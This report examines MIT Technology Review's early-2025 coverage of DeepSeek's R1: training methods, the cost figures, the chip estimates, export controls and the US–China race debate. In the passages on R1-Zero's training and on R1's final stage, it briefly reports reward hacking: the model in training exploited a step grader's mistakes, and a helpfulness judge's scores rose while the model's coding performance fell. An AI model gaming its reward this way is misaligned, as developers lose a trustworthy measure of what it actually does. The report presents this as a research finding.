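# MIT Technology Review's coverage of DeepSeek, January to February 2025

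## What DeepSeek released and what the magazine published

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that it said equalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. At the time, o1 was one of the most capable models on sale. Anyone could download R1 for free, and DeepSeek sold access to it for far less than OpenAI charged for o1. A week later, shares in American technology companies fell sharply.

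MIT Technology Review published eight items related to the release between 21 January and 4 February. Its reporters Caiwei Chen and James O'Donnell wrote five of them. The coverage dealt mainly with how DeepSeek had trained the model, what its success meant for American restrictions on chip sales to China, and how much electricity such models use.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started in 2015 that used AI to make trading decisions. He was born in Guangdong in 1985, earned two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University and had never studied or worked outside mainland China, according to the Bloomberg reporters Rai and Purnell (2025) in *What is China's DeepSeek*. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for Stanford University, describes DeepSeek as a side project of High-Flyer and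 writes that Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousands in 2021. Most of DeepSeek's researchers came straight from Chinese universities.

DeepSeek was already well known in China, where its V2 model had set off a price war in 2024 that drew in Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Few people elsewhere had heard of the company unless they worked in the field. Four days after R1's release, Chen still described it as "relatively unknown" in *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* (2025).

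DeepSeek developed R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it released in December 2024. V3 has about 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's responses. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text until it can continue any passage plausibly. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it to do so in a later stage, called post-training.

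DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in written steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Given a hard algebra problem, R1 may write out an approach, find a mistake and start again before stating a solution. Users of DeepSeek's app could read these steps as they appeared. The company had shown a preview of R1 in November, so specialists knew roughly what to expect.

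DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, which means it put the trained parameters online for anyone to download. The model's licence, the MIT License, also allows people to modify them, as the University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025) explained to general readers that month. Most news reports, including Chen's, called the model "open source". "Open weights" is more exact, because a company can release a model's parameters while withholding its training data and code.

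DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI soon said it suspected DeepSeek of having distilled OpenAI's models, and rumours that it had done so had circulated since the release of V3. When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI about its evidence, the company declined to give details.

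Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. After the first broad set of these rules, in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a slower version of its H100 chip that complied with them, and sold it to Chinese customers until the US tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Engineers measure training in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported in its technical report that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or about eight weeks of continuous running. Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference on every request, and pays more when the model writes out long chains of thought.

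### Two weeks of coverage

The magazine's eight items appeared in this order:

- 21 January: in a guest opinion piece, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin and the China policy analyst Paul Triolo argued that neither country could win such a race and that the two would do better to cooperate.
- 24 January: Chen's news feature argued that export controls, far from weakening Chinese AI, seemed to be driving companies such as DeepSeek to do more with fewer resources.
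- 28 January: O'Donnell, in an essay for the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, *The Algorithm*, suggested that if companies learned from R1 how to use existing resources better, building more data centres might not be the only route to better AI.
- 31 January: Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, explained in a long technical piece how DeepSeek had built R1 and predicted that other companies would follow its lead.
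- 31 January: O'Donnell reported a small test of R1's electricity use, which suggested that the model's long answers could eat up the energy saved in training.
- 3 February: the magazine held an online discussion for subscribers on what DeepSeek's breakthrough meant for AI.
- 4 February: Chen's guide to other Chinese AI startups made the case that DeepSeek was one of several companies worth watching.
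- 4 February: O'Donnell's newsletter essay "Three things to know" picked out what he thought would still matter once the excitement had died down.

Graylin and Triolo had at most a day to take account of R1, so their article is best read as an argument about the race in general that happened to be well timed. Chen's feature came out three days before the stock market fell, when most American readers had no particular reason to care about a laboratory in Hangzhou. Chen had already interviewed a former employee and several outside researchers, but DeepSeek did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

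O'Donnell published two pieces on energy three days apart. The first, on 28 January, came in the week after the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for new American data centres, when R1 looked like a reason to doubt that so much construction was necessary. By the second, on 31 January, he had a measurement that suggested the opposite.

### The market shock of 27 January

On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. (Mok gives the same dollar figure but puts the fall at 18%.) Shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, also fell. That day DeepSeek's app replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and DeepSeek's service had a major outage.

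According to Rai and Purnell, the market had bet since ChatGPT's launch that better AI would require ever more of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Meta and Microsoft had each committed $65 billion or more to capital spending for the year, largely on AI infrastructure. If a Chinese company could match the leading models with weaker chips and less money, some of the expected demand for Nvidia's chips might never arrive. Other observers thought cheaper models would force prices down and speed up adoption, which would be good for the industry as a whole. The day's trading reflected both views, and Meta closed higher.

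Little of this was new. DeepSeek had published V3's training figures in December and R1 a week before 27 January. But by the 27th the audience had grown. People had downloaded the app 1.6 million times by the 25th, and it led the iPhone charts in six countries, including the US, the UK and China. The timing suggests that investors were reacting to the model's sudden fame at least as much as to anything in the technical reports.

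Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day, recovering roughly 44% of the value lost. A 17% fall that erased $589 billion implies a starting value of nearly $3.5 trillion and leaves about $2.9 trillion, and 9% of that smaller base is roughly $260 billion.

MIT Technology Review put the sell-off at $1 trillion for the stock market as a whole. That is compatible with Nvidia's loss, which accounts for nearly three fifths of it, but Nvidia's figure is a much firmer measure of the shock. A Bloomberg headline that day described technology stocks as "on track" for a loss of $1 trillion, which was a projection made during trading and covered only one sector. Some large companies also gained that day, so the total lost by falling shares differs from the net change in the whole market.

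The magazine did little market reporting of its own, and none of its eight items is a story about the sell-off. On 27 January its weekday newsletter, *The Download*, led with Chen's feature and an article on quantum computing, according to Best of AI's summary (2025).

MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2025) opened on 28 January with O'Donnell's essay and gave DeepSeek the top two places in its list of recommended reading. Seven of the eight links in those two items went to other publications, including Wired on the app's transfer of American users' data to China, the Guardian on cyberattacks and the Financial Times on rival Chinese startups. The eighth went to Chen's article. The newsletter covered the sell-off, the market's worst day for Nvidia, in half a line, "DeepSeek mania has gripped the world and shaken the markets", with a link to 404 Media and no figures. Its quotation of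 the day came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who found it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". According to Best of AI's summary, the 29 January edition led with mice with two fathers and Meta's retreat from professional fact-checking.

It was reasonable for a technology magazine to leave share prices to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, which have staff who cover them. As a result, the magazine's coverage is useful on the model, chip policy and energy use, but offers little on the financial episode that made DeepSeek famous.

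### A standard from the time

Shortly after the sell-off, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked the reporter Karen Hao how the press should handle the story. Hao had covered AI and China for the Wall Street Journal, was writing a book about OpenAI, and had earlier been an AI editor at MIT Technology Review. Her answers, published in *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025), can be used to test the coverage.

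Hao said AI is a story about people, power and money as well as technology, so reporters should always ask who is behind a development and whom it will affect. She also advised writing about companies rather than countries. Many of the people who build these systems see themselves as competing in business or science, and American firms have an interest in presenting themselves as national assets because they want government protection. Readers should distrust DeepSeek's statements "because it's a company", and distrust OpenAI equally, whose leading models outsiders could not download and test.

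Chen's feature does well on the first count. It names the founder, traces the money to a hedge fund, describes working at DeepSeek through a former employee's account, and presents the performance results as the company's claims. The magazine does less well on the second count, because the headlines on Chen's feature and on Graylin and Triolo's piece both put the two countries at the centre, even though Graylin and Triolo were arguing against the race.

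Hao did not entirely follow her own rule. She told the Reuters Institute that DeepSeek had disproved the belief that progress in AI takes extraordinary sums of money, a conclusion that relies on the company's own account of its costs. She thought the reported number of chips was unlikely to be wrong by orders of magnitude, because export controls kept Chinese firms from getting many. Scarcity was a poor reason to believe the figure, since Chen had already reported outside estimates that Liang controlled anywhere from 10,000 to more than 50,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Hao may well have been right about the figure anyway, because a company can own that many chips and still train one model on 2,048.

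Her point about open weights is better supported, within limits. Anyone with enough computing power can run R1 and check its test scores, but they can't work out from the weights how many chips DeepSeek used, what it spent on failed experiments, or whether export controls helped or hindered it. The magazine therefore relied on the company's own technical papers for its coverage of training and cost. It based its case on export controls and the race with China on interviews and opinion, and its revised view of energy use on one small measurement.

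## Company papers as evidence: how R1 was trained, what it cost and what was released

Heaven's explainer of 31 January relies largely on two documents that DeepSeek wrote about its own models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers the reasoning training DeepSeek added to V3's base model. In September 2025 Nature published a revised R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement, and DeepSeek later expanded its own online version. These later versions include details that Heaven could not have seen, including what R1 itself cost to train.

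### R1-Zero and GRPO

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human ways of solving problems would narrow what the model tried. They applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, prompting it only to give some reasoning followed by an answer.

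A program could check the answer to every training question. The set included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming tasks and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to grade automatically. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

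To turn these rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The company had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and each answer receives a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers that earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. Training then makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the second and third less likely.

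If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by making an answer more probable, and it applies a small penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

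Heaven described GRPO as making an "educated guess", but the phrase better fits Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a half-written answer how much reward it will earn. GRPO compares the actual rewards of finished answers with the group's average. That average is only an estimate from a small sample, but calculating it doesn't require a second model, which saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts two copies of the model in memory for GRPO and three for PPO. It is less clear whether GRPO also gives better results. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning.

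Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Chen that DeepSeek had aimed for accurate answers rather than every logical step, which saved computing time. R1 still writes out many steps, averaging 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per problem on a set of 366 competition problems from 2024. His remark fits the rewards used in training, which depend only on the final answer and not on the steps leading to it. Grading each step requires deciding where it begins and whether it is correct. DeepSeek tried training a model to do this but gave up, partly because the model in training learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. It also tried a search method like the one behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

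Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" at which the model suddenly began to write "wait" and reconsider its work. According to the Nature supplement, "wait" became frequent only after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and it attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length to this change. The higher limit may therefore have contributed to the model's seemingly spontaneous habit of reconsidering its work.

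What the base model had already learned also matters. V3's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions. When DeepSeek tried the same kind of training on two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. Reinforcement learning seems to have drawn out abilities that a strong base model already had in some form, and DeepSeek's researchers interpret their results similarly.

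### How DeepSeek made R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese and was weak at tasks such as writing. Heaven wrote that DeepSeek produced R1 by training R1-Zero further, with human examples as a last tweak. Both parts of that are wrong. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and worked in four stages:

1. It collected several thousand worked solutions and fine-tuned the base model on them. R1-Zero had generated the raw solutions. People rewrote some in a more natural style, V3 rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.
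2. It applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3's base model, again from the start, on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

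R1 therefore learned from R1-Zero's reasoning through training text and inherited none of its parameters. The model from the second stage also contributed only text. The supervised stage was substantial. It used 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens, most of them machine-generated.

DeepSeek's scores after each training stage show what the extra work achieved. The last column gives the scores of OpenAI's o1 where DeepSeek had them. All scores are percentages except those for Codeforces, a programming contest site with a rating system much like that of chess.

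| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
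| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | – |

R1 follows instructions and handles ordinary requests far better than R1-Zero, but it scored lower on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and on graduate-level science questions.

The supervised examples also gave R1's chain of thought its engaging voice. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek trained R1 to use "I" because it thought users would prefer that. The company warns that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that it is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

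Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because their answers can be verified. Helpfulness can't be verified in the same way, so for the fourth stage DeepSeek trained another model to judge it. In one experiment, the scores it gave kept rising while the performance of the model being trained fell on programming problems. DeepSeek used these scores as rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

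### Did R1 equal o1?

DeepSeek's claim that R1 equalled o1 is accurate for mathematics and contest programming. R1's lead of 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME is not meaningful, because the exam has only 30 problems a year and the gap is less than a fifth of one problem. But o1 was well ahead on factual questions, and it also led by 61.7% to 53.3% on Aider, a test of editing code in several languages.

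DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores instead of testing o1 itself. Differences in testing conditions could easily change a score by more than a point or two. R1 may also have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. DeepSeek removed text that closely matched them but admits it could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME problems are a better test because they appeared after R1's training. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on them, and o1 averaged 12.0. The two models were also level in users' blind votes on the website Chatbot Arena in late January 2025, after an adjustment for style. R1 was therefore roughly as good as o1 at the things DeepSeek had trained it hardest to do.

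### The $6 million figure

Heaven's figure of "less than $6 million" comes from a table in the V3 report. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text V3 could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million.

The figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Since the figure is a notional rent, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Few people noticed that the table also has no line for training the early R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

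The number of hours is believable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. Training on the reported 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which over the reported hours is about 340 trillion per second on each H800 chip. An H800 can in theory do nearly three times as many at 16-bit precision, and more at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces mixture-of-experts language systems back to Google's work in 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden departure from earlier work.

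All of this concerns V3. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the reasoning training only in the Nature supplement: 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the supervised data and 41,000 for R1. At the same $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours come to $294,000. The hours match the running times in the same supplement, since 512 chips for 198 hours is about 101,000 GPU-hours and 512 chips for 80 hours is about 41,000. Adding V3's cost brings the total to $5.87 million, so "less than $6 million" happens to be true of the two runs together. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of R1 leaves out about 95% of that total. The $294,000 also excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

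Heaven reported larger figures alongside DeepSeek's. Friedman, one of the people he quoted, thought the true cost might be "10 times as much", or about $56 million. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, put the value of DeepSeek's chips at about $1 billion. These estimates don't contradict the V3 report, because they measure different things. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $6 million at face value as the cost of training one model, but objected to comparing it with everything American companies spend. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that, with costs falling about fourfold a year, a cheaper model of V3's quality was due. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. He was still right to compare the training costs of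 individual models, although he gave no exact figure for Claude that a reader could check.

### Fifty thousand of which chip?

The $1 billion figure is based on an estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, which both Heaven and Chen wrongly identified. Heaven wrote that they were H100s. Chen, whose earlier feature gave a range of 10,000 to more than 50,000, suggested they were A100s, an older generation.

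The estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Its *DeepSeek Debates* gives a figure of about 50,000 "Hopper" chips and warns that this "is not the same as 50,000 H100". The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia also made for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and additional H20s. With a total of 50,000, about 30,000 would be H20s.

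The error came from prominent people. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and the German technology site Heise suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole generation of chips it belongs to. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote to his essay. Chen's upper figure may well be the SemiAnalysis estimate applied to the wrong chip. DeepSeek did own some A100s, since it used them for its preparatory experiments on R1.

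The mix matters because a fleet of mostly H20s has far less computing power for training than the same number of H100s. The fleet was still large, and SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on chips above $500 million and rejected the common description of the company as a side project. Its $1.6 billion figure, which also circulated at the time, covers servers as a whole. At Amodei's implied price of $20,000 a chip, even the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. A company hoping to copy DeepSeek would need to rent or own such a cluster and pay for its own failures.

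### What DeepSeek released

"Open weights" describes R1 better than "open source", because DeepSeek did not release the full training data or the reinforcement learning software. It published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, along with code for running them and a sample of its data. The Nature supplement gives the number of training examples of each kind and prints a few, which is enough to help other researchers build something similar but not to repeat the training run.

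The released weights are useful on their own. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), for example, built new models from them. The distilled models made the results of the reasoning training available to people with modest hardware, and were surprisingly strong. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

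In "Three things to know", O'Donnell asked whether openness and American competitiveness could go together. Altman had just conceded that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" over open source. A company that publishes its weights and methods lets its rivals use them, and Amodei expected American laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon. This spreads the benefit across borders but gives companies less commercial reason to publish. The US can also gain from a Chinese company's openness without being as open itself. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly used V3's architecture.

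Under a December 2026 policy, DeepSeek will withhold the weights of models at its highest risk level. The R1 paper had already acknowledged the underlying problem that anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

### Did everyone follow?

Heaven predicted that other companies would follow DeepSeek's lead, but the biggest American ones did not need to for the central idea, using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, and according to Amodei, Anthropic and many others had also found that the technique worked. DeepSeek added a published description of its training method and a strong model.

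The forecast was fairly accurate for researchers outside those companies. The Nature supplement lists three follow-up projects from 2025, one by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher there, told Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" as others applied its methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and code. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on training a language model to play Go, calls GRPO "widely used". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the same formula, with the same rewards of 1 and 0, sixteen months after R1's release. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, but the two later papers are evidence that researchers are using GRPO.

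Such use supports DeepSeek's account of its method in a way that the company's own paper could not, because each successful attempt tests whether the recipe works, but it doesn't support the account of costs. Outsiders can confirm the model's size from the released files, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* did, counting about 653 billion parameters in V3's routed experts alone. But the files don't show how many tokens DeepSeek trained on, as Amodei pointed out, so readers must rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the token count and the GPU-hours.

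## Interviews and opinion as evidence: chip export controls and the US–China race

In her feature of 24 January 2025, Chen wrote that early evidence showed the export controls "are not working as intended", because they seemed to be pushing companies such as DeepSeek to become more efficient, pool their resources and collaborate. DeepSeek's technical papers can't settle this because they don't cover what the company would have done with better chips. Chen relied instead on interviews, both her own and those Liang had given to the Chinese press.

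### The people behind Chen's argument

Chen's main source was Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee who was studying for a doctorate at Northwestern University. Wang told her that DeepSeek had reworked its training to ease the strain on its chips, which Nvidia had capped at half the speed of its top products. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, said the controls had forced Chinese companies to use computing power far more efficiently. Chen also quoted two academics, though not on whether export controls work. Hancheng Cao of Emory University thought R1 would help researchers with few resources, and Thomas Qitong Cao of Tufts University described young Chinese researchers' attachment to open source.

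The remaining two, Wang and Sheehan, also told Chen things that weaken her case. Wang remembered having abundant computing resources at DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity forced the company to innovate. Sheehan expected a lot of consolidation among Chinese AI companies because they lacked computing power.

Chen also quoted a July 2024 interview in which Liang said that most Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that less efficient use of data could raise this to four times. If he was right, a chip shortage would hurt a typical Chinese company more than an American one. Liang was describing the industry as a whole; DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, and V3 suggests it largely did. He also said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, a remark that TMTPost, a Chinese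 technology outlet, recalled in July 2026.

Controls can force a company to be efficient and still hold it back. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), which appeared four days after Chen's feature, Sheehan again called DeepSeek's efficiency a likely side effect of the controls. His colleague Sam Winter-Levy answered "Almost certainly not" when asked whether export controls had stopped mattering.

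### Which chips China could buy, and when

The headline on Chen's feature says a Chinese model "overcame" US sanctions. Whether it did depends on when Nvidia could lawfully sell each chip to China. The table gives those dates and Nvidia's specifications for each chip's 16-bit arithmetic speed and its links to neighbouring chips.

| Chip | Lawful sale to China | Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Links (gigabytes a second) |
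|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | 312 | 600 |
| H100 | Never | 989 | 900 |
| H800 | 2023, until October | 989 | 400 |
| H20 | From 2024; licence needed from April 2025 | 148 | 900 |

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links, as it did with the H800. Wang's "half the speed" is about right for the H800's links, which run at 44% of the H100's speed, but wrong for arithmetic, which AI training mostly consists of and which both chips do equally fast. In October 2023 the US dropped the link limit and based its restrictions on arithmetic speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fast links but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

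Slow links still matter because no single chip can hold a model of V3's size. Engineers divide the model among many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits individual calculations across the chips in a server and depends heavily on the links that Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that they avoided this method in training because of the slower links. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside part of every chip to manage communication while the rest calculated.

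This is better evidence for Chen's thesis than anything in her article, because it connects a specific restriction to a specific piece of engineering. But the restriction was fairly mild. The H800 was available only because the first rule had a gap. The A100s that Liang stockpiled were also legal if he bought them before autumn 2022. R1's known hardware is therefore of kinds that Nvidia once sold legally to China, although DeepSeek has not published its purchase dates. The 2022 rule was "not working as intended" in that it let a powerful chip through, but R1 came too early to test the stricter rule that replaced it.

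### What DeepSeek might have done with more chips

Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made much the same point at the time: DeepSeek may have acquired its chips before the controls were effective. O'Donnell similarly cautioned in his 28 January essay that export controls take years to have an effect. Winter-Levy said the controls began to have a real effect in October 2023. He added that Nvidia's newest generation of chips had only just begun to reach American data centres, so a gap could reopen as US companies trained on them.

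Measuring the controls' effect on DeepSeek would require comparing R1 with the model the company would have built without them, which nobody can observe. With 20,000 unrestricted H100s, DeepSeek might have put less effort into efficiency, as Chen's argument implies, or it might have used the same methods on a larger scale and overtaken OpenAI. R1's success is compatible with both. Looking only at DeepSeek also leaves out any company that gave up for lack of chips, which journalists would be unlikely to cover because it had no model to release.

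DeepSeek was an unusual company. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that DeepSeek was under no commercial pressure and had probably run its own data centre since 2019. He thought most people should pause before drawing larger conclusions from it. He also expected DeepSeek and other Chinese firms to start buying Nvidia's products at once if the US loosened its controls, which suggests that they did not see a shortage of chips as an advantage.

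Amodei used DeepSeek as an argument for tighter export controls in the same essay that discussed the company's costs. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A company might smuggle the few tens of thousands of chips needed to produce R1, but he thought smuggling millions would be far harder. He saw DeepSeek's mix of chips as evidence that the controls were working, because without them the company would have owned only H100s.

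His argument relies on a forecast of how much computing power the most important systems will need, which R1 could neither confirm nor refute. Winter-Levy argued more modestly that DeepSeek had cast doubt on whether controls could stop China from training any highly capable model, but he saw nothing in R1 to suggest they couldn't slow the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces. Serving a model to a billion people takes far more chips than training it once. Chen's evidence therefore counts against the most ambitious aim of the controls but doesn't test the others.

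### Graylin and Triolo's case for cooperation

Graylin and Triolo went further than Chen, making the boldest claim in the magazine's coverage. In an opinion piece that appeared the day after R1's release but doesn't name DeepSeek, they wrote that the gap in capability between leading US and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared" and that Chinese companies were getting nearly equal results with a small fraction of the computing power.

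From this they argued that the race was not worth running. They said American restrictions had backfired by leading China to speed up its efforts at self-sufficiency, and cited Gina Raimondo, who had administered the controls as commerce secretary and had recently called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand". They thought the greater danger was that extremists or criminals would use advanced AI to cause widespread harm, because such groups have much less to lose than China, which, like any state with nuclear weapons, has to consider retaliation. They recommended that the two governments stop treating AI as a contest only one side can win, agree on common safety standards and rules, and research shared problems together.

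The claim about the gap was too strong even then. R1 had caught up with o1, but OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, and Sheehan noted on 28 January that o3 dramatically outperformed o1 in early reports. Among models on sale, the gap had nearly closed in the subjects where R1 was strongest. But the case for cooperation doesn't depend on the gap having closed completely. If both countries will soon have dangerous systems whatever the US does, they have reason to talk even if one is a few months ahead. Winter-Levy, who favoured keeping the controls, also thought that neither country was likely to hold a lasting monopoly and that people should start planning for that.

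Both writers had business interests in the question. Graylin was a global vice president of HTC, the Taiwanese electronics company, and ran its Chinese business until 2023. Triolo was a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies on politics and regulation in China and elsewhere. People in such jobs benefit from easier trade with China, much as Amodei benefits from restrictions on his Chinese competitors.

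The magazine returned to the subject in November 2025, in a joint series with the Financial Times. Chen debated John Thornhill, the newspaper's innovation editor, on the headline question of whether China was about to win the race. Thornhill opened by describing how China looked from abroad like the coming AI superpower. The piece was again an exchange of opinion, and its headline still framed AI as a race between countries, which Graylin and Triolo had attacked in the same magazine ten months earlier.

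### The other Chinese startups

Chen's guide of 4 February recommended four companies: StepFun; Zhipu; ModelBest, which specialises in small models; and Infinigence AI, which helps customers combine chips from different makers. She reported that two better-known startups, Moonshot and MiniMax, were retreating from building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Such a retreat would be the consolidation Sheehan had expected.

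Both companies later recovered. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States by September 2026, when Chan (2026) of the Associated Press called it powerful in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. MiniMax went on to build its M2 model, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the same month as Zhipu. The Star's *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* reported that MiniMax's and Zhipu's shares soared on their debuts.

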